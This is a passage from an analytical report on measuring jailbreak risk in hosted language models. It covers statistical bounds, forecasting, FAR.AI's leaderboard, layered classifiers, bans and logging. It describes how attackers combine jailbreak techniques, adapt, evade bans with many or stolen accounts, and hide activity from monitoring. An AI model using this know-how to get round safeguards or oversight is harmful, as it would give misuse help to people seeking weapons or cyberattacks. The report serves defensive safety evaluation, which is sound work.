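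Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and succeeds 60 times. Specialists sort the successes into 14 kinds. Six kinds occurred once, three occurred twice, and the other five made up the remaining 48 successes. The estimated chance of finding a new kind is 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%, for the next attempt and 6 in 60, or 10%, for the next success.

This estimate is useful because it describes the risk that remains after repairs. Before any repairs, 0.6% of attempts succeeded. If the developer blocks all 14 known kinds without creating new weaknesses, about 0.06% should still succeed. That is a tenfold improvement, but someone who made another 1,000 attempts would still have about a 45% chance of finding a new jailbreak. A related formula, based on how many kinds were seen once and how many were seen twice, gives a rough minimum of $6^2/(2 \times 3) = 6$ undiscovered kinds.

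The estimated chance that the next success will be a new kind of jailbreak depends on how the specialists sort the successes. Suppose the most common kind accounts for 18 of them, but a stricter specialist counts these as 18 different kinds. The number of kinds seen only once then rises from 6 to 24, and the estimated chance rises from 10% to 40%. A developer should set the sorting rules before the test, preferably by counting two jailbreaks as the same kind if one repair would block both.

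Adaptive attackers cause a more serious problem because the Good–Turing estimate assumes that attempts are independent draws with constant odds of success. A person who gets a partial answer builds on it, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this problem in fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs. They found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understated the remaining risk, and that an engineer who trusted them might have needed to continue testing for orders of magnitude longer. Human attackers can change their strategy far more radically than a fuzzer.

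Attackers may also search where the testers never looked. The bounty on Anthropic's third system produced no universal jailbreak at nearly full detail, so $f_1$ for such jailbreaks was zero, and so was the estimated chance of finding one. The experts outside the bounty did find them. The estimate would have applied to people who search like the bounty participants, and the experts searched differently.

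These methods are still worth using if developers check their predictions. A developer could use the first half of a red-teaming exercise to predict how many new kinds of attack will appear in the second half, then bring in a different team and see whether the prediction still holds. If the new team finds far more than expected, the estimate does not carry over to other attackers.

### Reports that never reach the record

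All of these estimates depend on a complete record of successes, but outside researchers often have no good way to report theirs. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

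Researchers must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they can report a chemical or biological jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic forbids participants from discussing weaknesses without its consent, even after they are fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers outside the programmes break the companies' usage policies if they try to get harmful outputs, and legal protections for security researchers may not apply to them.

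There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it. But permanent secrecy biases the public record, because a company can publicize only the tests in which nobody succeeded. Developers also judge jailbreak reports themselves, often by rules that outsiders can't see. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

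Anthropic has since opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer. It would also publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. If it recorded how often different researchers reported the same jailbreak, it would have the overlap data needed for capture–recapture. To collect that data, it would have to reward repeat reports as well as first ones, because researchers would otherwise have little reason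 to send them.

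## Statistical bounds on rare successes

If a red team never succeeds, a developer can calculate how high the success rate could be before that many failures in a row would be surprising. The Good–Turing estimate of the team's chance of finding a new jailbreak is too optimistic here, because it is zero even though a few more attempts might have produced one.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any value of $p$ that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The values that remain satisfy

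$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of attempts succeed. The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, 3,000 straight failures would occur less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.1%.

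At a success rate of 0.1%, 100,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes. To keep the chance of any success in 100,000 attempts below 5%, the success rate $p$ has to be under about 5 in 10 million. Showing that takes about 5.8 million attempts with no successes. For the same 5% limit, a test generally needs about 58 times as many attempts as the number it is meant to cover.

For comparison, Gray Swan counts 8.5 million red-teaming conversations across all its work on many models. It also reports success rates thousands of times higher than 5 in 10 million for even the best-defended models, so a record of that length with no successes is not achievable for now.

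The bounded claim is about attackers, though, and an attacker can make many attempts, so the developer has to count each attacker as one trial when using this formula. To show that at most 1% of novices succeed, the developer would need 299 recruits, all of whom fail. If each can spend $10,000 over three months, the study could cost about $3 million. A limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 recruits. In Anthropic's first bounty, none of the roughly 183 active participants got answers to all ten questions, which gives a limit of about 1.6% per participant. That limit applies only to people who resemble the participants and put in about as much effort.

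### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a team makes 3,000 attempts by sending 30 prompts 100 times each. If success depends mostly on the prompt, the team has effectively run about 30 trials, and the upper bound on the share of prompts that work is 9.5%, not 0.1%. Automated red teaming is especially prone to this problem because a program can produce thousands of variations on a few ideas.

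The test attempts also have to resemble the attempts that real attackers will make. If 1% of real attempts use a method that the testers never tried, and that method works one time in ten, the overall success rate is at least 0.1%. Yet the testers could see no successes with their own methods, however many times they repeated them.

Real attackers also learn, and once one finds a reliable method, the success rate for everyone who knows it may be close to 100%. The formula can at best bound how soon the first success arrives, and it provides little information about how many will follow.

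Finally, a human or automated grader has to recognise each success. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked an automated grader against human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If misses are random, a developer can compensate by running about 30% more trials, or 7.6 million instead of 5.8 million. But no number of trials will reveal a kind of success that the grader always misses.

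The same grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses as jailbreaks. At that rate, 5.8 million failed attempts would produce over 130,000 false alarms. People would have to check them all before the developer could report that no attempt had succeeded, and they would be somewhat tempted to explain away the inconvenient ones.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem well before it arose for language models. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recall in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that their work on it began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to about 340 years.

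Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for ultrahigh dependability often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. It is hard to build software that reliable, and even harder to demonstrate its reliability. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation.

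An AI developer can run trials more quickly than an aircraft manufacturer. At ten cents each, 5.8 million automated attempts would cost $580,000, and a large company could run them in days. But an aircraft manufacturer can record the conditions its planes fly through and test under similar ones. For a model behind an API, making the trials resemble what attackers will do is much harder than running enough of them, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses.

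One reply is that testing is never the only evidence, because engineers also know how a system was designed and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results, but someone could choose a starting belief that favors the conclusion they want. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors address this problem by specifying only a small part of the starting belief and assuming the worst case for the rest.

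Suppose the developer is willing to say, before testing, that there is a probability $\theta$ that the success rate is at most $p_0$. It wants to show that the rate is below some higher limit $b$. After $n$ failed attempts, its confidence in that is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-p_0)^n}{\theta(1-p_0)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The worst case puts the rest of the probability just above $b$, where an unsafe system is most likely to survive the test.

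In this example, $b$ is 5.1 in 10 million, the rate needed for the 100,000 attempts above, and $p_0$ is 1 in 10 million. The simple formula requires 5.8 million clean trials for 95% confidence. A developer that starts out 90% sure of $p_0$ needs about 1.8 million, but one that starts out 50% sure needs about 7.1 million.

So the method helps only developers who already have strong evidence. For a protective system in a power station, that evidence might come from a simple design and decades of use. Testers have broken earlier models' safeguards so often that it is hard to see what would make anyone 90% sure that a new model's safeguards fail less than once in 10 million attempts.

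### Forecasting from failed attempts

Counting successes also ignores that some failures come much closer to success than others. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 is more worrying than one it refuses a billion times in a row, although a single attempt with either will almost certainly fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to predict successes before any have occurred.

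They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model gives the harmful answer when someone sends that prompt once. They measure this for a few hundred prompts and then predict how high the best prompt's probability will be among many thousands. To do so they convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the worst flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

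$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the score back to a probability.

The number of zeros in the odds therefore shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works one time in a million (six zeros) and the best in 1,000 works about one time in 32,000 (four and a half zeros, a quarter fewer). If the pattern continues, the best prompt in 10,000 should work about one time in 2,400, and the best in 100,000 about one time in 340. An attacker who finds that last prompt can send it repeatedly until it works.

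Jones and colleagues tested this with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a helpful-only model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict how well the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would do. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the best of 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been off by much more than that.

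The direction of the errors matters for safety. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the prompts did so 72% of the time. The simpler method underestimated the risk more often because ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

These results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other wording of the same answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used hundreds of sampled full responses and searched them for a key term. Its predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

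For a safety case, the main weakness is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000. A developer whose 100 test prompts all failed can use the forecasts to see whether a success is likely across many more prompts of the same kind, but the forecasts don't cover a completely different kind of prompt that someone might write. The developer can also make these forecasts most easily, because it can read probabilities directly from the model, while an outsider may have to pay for many samples.

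### Probabilities too small to sample

Other researchers have tried to estimate tiny probabilities without having to observe the event. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often random text of a given kind would make a very small model produce a particular next word. They picked words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran each model about 4 billion times to learn the true values, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

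The best methods used importance sampling, which deliberately makes the rare event more common and then corrects for it. If the tester draws a certain input 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success. This is a kind of red teaming that produces a probability as well as a list of attacks. However, the tester has to know how likely each input normally is, and nobody knows how likely a given jailbreak is among the prompts that criminals will write next year.

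If the search finds no input that works, importance sampling estimates the probability as zero, as ordinary testing would. Wu and Hilton therefore tried a method that doesn't need a successful input. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. The 65,536 runs then yield about 4 billion artificial runs. This method was less accurate than importance sampling, but it might work where searching cannot. For example, Wu and Hilton describe a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. It is easy to estimate the probability of a chosen output from this model, even though finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

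Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models. Their new method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. If each of six stages has a one in ten chance given the one before, the whole series has a one in a million chance. The new method usually beat the recombination method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

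A developer arguing that a model is safe should prefer the second kind of scoring, since underestimating the risk could get people killed, while overestimating it mostly costs money. But we can't yet learn much about jailbreaks from either study, because both concern a single word from a tiny model, while a weapons protocol is thousands of words from a very large model with filters around it.

### Counting effort instead of attempts

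Attempts also differ a lot in the effort they take, so a success rate after ten attempts may not show how hard the attacker had to work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measures the attacker's effort in computing operations and plots how the share of harmful requests that succeed changes with that effort. Security engineers have long similarly judged locks and ciphers by the work needed to break them.

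One study tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack. The first used ready-made templates, the second had another model rewrite failed prompts, and the third, which needed the most computation, used the target's weights to optimise the text. Against the Qwen2.5 models, the computation needed for a 50% success rate grew 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest with the weight-based attack, but less than threefold with templates. The template attack still succeeded 94% of the time within ten tries on the largest model. Testing only the weight-based attack would have suggested that size was a good defence.

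Extra safety training also had uneven effects, making one model slightly harder to break with templates but much easier to break with the attack that used its weights. Under the template attack, the effort needed to break that model differed about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average over categories could hide a poorly protected one.

This is closer to a bounded claim than a success rate is, because it includes a budget. But computation is a poor measure of the budget for attacks on an API. Even the most compute-intensive result for the largest Qwen2.5 model needed only about as much computation as a modern AI chip can do in a second at full speed. An attacker on a hosted service probably spends far more on skilled labour, replacement accounts and fees than on computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues also allowed at most ten queries and did not adapt their attacks to particular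 defences.

In the paper's most relevant experiment for an API, attack text optimised against a tiny open model worked on 15% of requests to a larger one, and further effort brought no improvement. An attacker can do this optimisation privately, so the developer may see only the last few messages of a very long search.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is meant to estimate the cost in dollars of breaking the leading hosted models. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them to work with any request. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by hand by an experienced red-teamer.

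They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose. Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. Timm and colleagues called it a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

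| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On the weaker models, the expert's combinations succeeded far more often than random ones. About 6% of random combinations broke Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The random results therefore understate what a competent attacker could do, even with the same techniques.

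*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a lowest price of $24 per jailbreak, for cyber requests to Grok 4.5, which is the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it works reliably, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost of finding and confirming the first one, which was $206 for the same model and area. A criminal group could easily afford either amount. The $14,200 reported for the strongest models comes from the second calculation, so it isn't comparable with the $24.

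The launch post also describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every area, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak of that model in biology.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

For each model and area, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of a first jailbreak roughly as

$$\text{cost} = c \times k \times \frac{V}{W},$$

where $c$ is the price of one attempt, $k$ is the number of attempts spent on each combination, $V$ is the number of combinations tested and $W$ is the number that work. They add a correction for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. If nothing works, $W$ is zero and the cost is infinite. They therefore replace $W$ with about 3, the most that a clean record allows at 95% confidence.

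With 1,000 random combinations, the attacker would have to test about 334 on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues calculate that confirming a universal jailbreak takes 103 attempts, so the whole search would take about 34,000. They do not publish the price of an attempt, but a total of $14,200 implies about 41 cents each.

However, this is the cost for an attacker who runs all 103 attempts on every combination. A thriftier attacker would try each combination eight times and drop it if fewer than half of the attempts worked. This reduced the estimated cost on the two weaker models by a factor of roughly 5 to 11. The report gives the same floor of $14,200 for both attackers, but under its own formula the thriftier attacker's floor should be much lower, probably between $1,000 and $3,000.

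The same $14,200 also appears for every model and area in which no universal jailbreak was found, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The formula is supposed to use each model's own prices, so identical results suggest that the floor was calculated from a shared price. The floor can't show that Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or that either is harder to break in biology than Grok 4.5.

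The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on an attacker's average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. If 3 combinations in 1,000 work, someone who tries them in random order has a 5% chance of finding a working one within the first 17, at a cost of about $700. If many people try, some of them will find one that early.

### What the price leaves out

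The most serious omission is adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left them out because they were too expensive to run at this scale. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI has used an automated search to produce universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems, so the omitted attacks are the ones most likely to succeed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The price is also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone who had to build them would pay more, while someone who found a working jailbreak online would pay almost nothing.

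The grader's errors also make the 75% bar harder to reach. If the grader misses 23.6% of real successes, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology it missed a third, so a jailbreak that worked on every request might score only 67% and fail. This could partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and the grader may miss fewer successes when the answers are very detailed. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right, but grading errors do weaken the claim that a model had no universal jailbreaks.

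Before using any jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a harmful answer to one of the 36 technical cyber requests, which is enough to refute the absolute claim for that model. Fable 5 answered none of these requests in 360 attempts, because the API blocked every attempt before the model could respond. The graders did not check whether any model's answers were correct or would have helped a real attacker.

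FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get the model to help with these weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that any developer could meet the standard with defences that others have already described and deployed, such as separate filters and monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activity.

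If a model fails the standard, cheap combinations of mostly public techniques still work against it, which is strong evidence against a claim of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence for such a claim, and FAR.AI says that a pass does not certify a model as secure. That evidence may weaken further as developers train against the listed techniques, unless FAR.AI adds new ones at least as quickly as attackers do.

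## Monitoring, account bans and the value of several layers

FAR.AI's estimate of $14,200 for a universal jailbreak assumes that the attacker can make about 34,000 attempts without losing access. On a real service, the developer would have many chances to notice the attack. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 led to a ban, the attacker would lose about 34 accounts. A developer can therefore support a bounded claim with evidence about monitoring and bans, as well as evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find.

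### What each layer adds

| Layer | What it adds | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking in real time | Stops an answer before the attacker has it | Must decide in seconds, often from one conversation |
| Review after the fact | Finds patterns across many requests | The attacker may already have the answers |
| Bans | Interrupt long projects and make failed attempts costly | The attacker can open another account |
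| Identity checks | Make new accounts scarce | Stolen and borrowed accounts pass them |
| Vetted access | Gives specialists help that the developer blocks for everyone else | Creates accounts that are worth stealing |
| Patching | Makes a known jailbreak useless to everyone who has it | The developer must first learn of the jailbreak |

Several of these layers depend on each other. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators followed up and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. Without their investigation, the classifier would have stopped some requests, but nobody would have learned about the platform.

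Review can also reveal a plan that is not apparent from any single message. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Either conversation on its own could come from the company's own security staff.

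### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of requests, or one in 8,000. If they all miss the same requests, 5% get through, or one in 20. The three separate miss rates are identical in both cases, so they can't show which case applies. The correct calculation is

$$\Pr[\text{all miss}] = m_1 \times m_{2|1} \times m_{3|1,2},$$

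where $m_{2|1}$ is the share of requests that the second layer misses among those that got past the first, and $m_{3|1,2}$ is the share that the third misses among those that got past both.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives far too low an estimate if even a small share of harmful requests gets past every layer. Suppose each of three layers misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses were fully independent, about 0.0125% of harmful requests would get through. If instead 1% of harmful requests are of a kind that all three layers always miss, and the remaining misses are independent, about 1% get through, roughly 80 times as many. Adding a fourth layer that also misses those requests would barely help.

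Different layers are likely to fail on some of the same requests. If a developer trains refusals and classifiers on similar examples, an unusual request may confuse both. Attackers also look for requests that get past every layer, so layers that fail independently on ordinary harmful requests may not do so under attack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests against a system where the best ordinary attack had succeeded on none.

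Layers can also fail together without an attacker. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. One internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so reviewers had no flagged exchanges to check.

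Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but concluded that other, similar faults were more likely than it had believed.

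The contractors' platforms were not the public API, but deployment errors happen there too. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August risk report, a bug weakened a biology safeguard on one deployment surface for a few days after Fable 5's launch. If there is a 1% chance at any given moment that some fault has disabled every layer, the average miss rate can't fall below 1%, however good the layers are when they run.

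### A weak layer behind a strong one

Testing only the complete system can hide a layer that has stopped working. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested the same underlying model with full production safeguards, with the biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test measured whether the model would help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

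All the production variants refused every request. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused 100%. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio notes that this reduces the direct risk, but that the help might still transfer to a dangerous sequence.

On this task OpenAI had little more than one working layer, but anyone who tested only the production system would have seen perfect results and might have credited it with two. An attacker who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance, and so would a vetted user for whom OpenAI had turned them off. The model also had the capability, since the variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task.

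SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, four days after receiving access. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. This is a good reason to give outside testers this kind of access before release. But the retest used the same benchmark, so it is weaker evidence about how the variant handles related requests.

The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards individually to find the weak component, and together to find failures that can arise from how they interact even when each works alone. To estimate $m_{2|1}$, a developer would also need to collect the attacks that got past one layer and run the next layer on only those. Testing on a fresh set of ordinary harmful requests would give a different number, and would probably make the next layer look more effective.

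### The race between success and a ban

An attacker who keeps trying may succeed before the developer bans the account. Suppose each attempt has probability $s$ of obtaining the harmful help and, independently, probability $d$ of triggering a ban. For the first success to come on attempt $k$, the previous $k-1$ attempts must have produced neither a success nor a ban. Adding up the probabilities for every $k$ gives

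$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\big[(1-s)(1-d)\big]^{k-1}s=\frac{s}{s+d-sd}.$$

If each attempt has a probability $s$ = 0.001 of succeeding and $d$ = 0.05 of leading to a ban, an attacker with one account succeeds before being banned about 2% of the time. On average, the attacker succeeds or is banned after about 20 attempts, far fewer than it would usually take to succeed.

However, an attacker with 100 accounts has about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. Improving detection enough to double the ban chance to 10% per attempt reduces this only to 63%, whereas limiting the attacker to five accounts at the original ban rate reduces it to about 9%.

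The calculation also assumes that bans are immediate. If an account can make 200 more attempts after the one that triggers the ban, its chance of success rises from 2% to about 20%. A program can send that many requests before a human reviews the account. A developer relying on bans should therefore measure how many more requests an account can send after it first looks suspicious, and perhaps slow the account down during the review.

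Bans work better against someone who needs a lot of help. Suppose an attacker has a method that works 90% of the time, but each message carries a 5% chance of a ban. An account then lasts 20 messages on average and yields about 18 answers, so a project that needs 200 answers would use up about 11 accounts. Bans are therefore most useful if OpenAI is right that biological attackers need repeated troubleshooting.

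In practice, both $s$ and $d$ change. Attackers carry what they learned to the next account, and they can do much of the work on an open model, where nobody can ban them. The developer can also link new accounts to banned ones or patch a method before it works reliably. Treating the 100 accounts as independent ignores these effects, so the result could be too high or too low.

Real cases suggest that $d$ can be very small. One criminal group stole an API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An agent can send thousands of requests in that time, so the chance of a ban per request was probably far below 5%. That case didn't involve Anthropic's most capable models, which have stricter monitoring.

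### Identity checks and vetted access

In the example with $s = 0.001$ and $d = 0.05$, an attacker uses about 51 accounts for each success. At $5 per account, that costs $255. If each account needs a new verified identity that costs $500 on the black market, the total is $25,500. These prices are invented, but they show how an identity check can raise the attacker's costs a hundredfold without making the model any harder to jailbreak. The useful measurement is therefore the cost of obtaining another account after a ban.

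Anthropic's identity check requires individuals to provide a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Someone who verifies an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that the company was asking only some users for ID, in certain cases. Selective checks spare most honest users the trouble, but an attacker can abandon any account that triggers one and open another. The check then works much like a ban, because the attacker loses the account but never has to buy an identity.

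The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic also describes proxy services that create thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, so 100 accounts is a modest assumption.

A stolen key is especially hard to handle because it belongs to a legitimate customer who has passed every check. Resellers cause a related problem. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic could not have learned anything about those customers by checking the account holder's identity.

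Vetted access instead uses identity to decide who may get sensitive help. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for biology. Only biosecurity testers who have passed extra vetting should get answers to the narrow set of most dangerous requests. Verified researchers could get help with other research that has notable potential for misuse. Everyone should get answers about ordinary biology, including harmless questions on risky topics.

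Anthropic's investigations show why a classifier can't do this sorting alone. In two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely with stated medical aims. The classifier let most of this through by design, because it targets help that would let novices make known weapons. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison, and the text of a request may not reveal which the user wants. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

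That conclusion seems right about the classifier, but it relies heavily on vetting. The people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. A passport check would have confirmed their names without revealing what their institutions planned to do with the results. Researchers may not know this themselves. Anthropic mentions the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of employees thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

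Vetting can also be superficial. Outside vendors had screened the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms, but the company admits that a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of those vendors before April 2026. A developer that loosens safeguards for vetted users therefore needs a separate bounded claim for that access configuration. That claim should cover attacks by impostors, dishonest employees and people who steal vetted accounts.

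### What silence in the logs proves

Anthropic says its cyber investigations covering December 2025 to August 2026 found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That could mean the safeguards deterred attackers, few attackers had tried yet, or Anthropic missed some of them. Fable was generally available for only about nine weeks of that period.

Detecting no misuse is stronger evidence that none occurred if the developer was likely to notice an attack. If each misuse campaign has probability $q$ of detection, $n$ independent campaigns all escape notice with probability $(1-q)^n$. Suppose the logs cover 60% of attackers' activity and reviewers catch half of the campaigns in them. Then $q$ is 30%, and five campaigns would all escape notice 17% of the time. Detecting nothing is therefore about six times as likely if there were no campaigns as if there were five. If $q$ is only 5%, it is about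 1.3 times as likely, which is almost no evidence that there were no campaigns.

Coverage should be measured as the share of attackers' traffic that is logged, which may be much lower than the share for all traffic because attackers can choose where to send their requests. OpenAI usually keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation, but it excludes the prompts and answers of customers approved for zero data retention. It can withdraw that exemption if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Automated checks still run for these customers, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the existing checks judge each interaction separately, so they could miss a plan like the one Houze describes.

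Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule to close this gap, but the rule made the models hard to use for many customers, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a compromise in which customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, which partly reopens the gap.

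OpenAI is introducing a similar system. In both systems, software looks for patterns across requests while the customer keeps control of the data. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a suspected risk but not what the user wrote, while Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. This should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, or a reseller that didn't care what its users were doing. That risk is not hypothetical, since the chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

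Usage records are also split across other companies' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), data from customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock stays with Amazon, and data from Google Cloud stays with Google. An attacker could split a project between these platforms and send the most sensitive part to another developer's model. Anthropic's logs would then show fewer dangerous requests even as the research continued. The chikungunya platform's developer did something similar by modifying the service to send biology requests to more permissive models.

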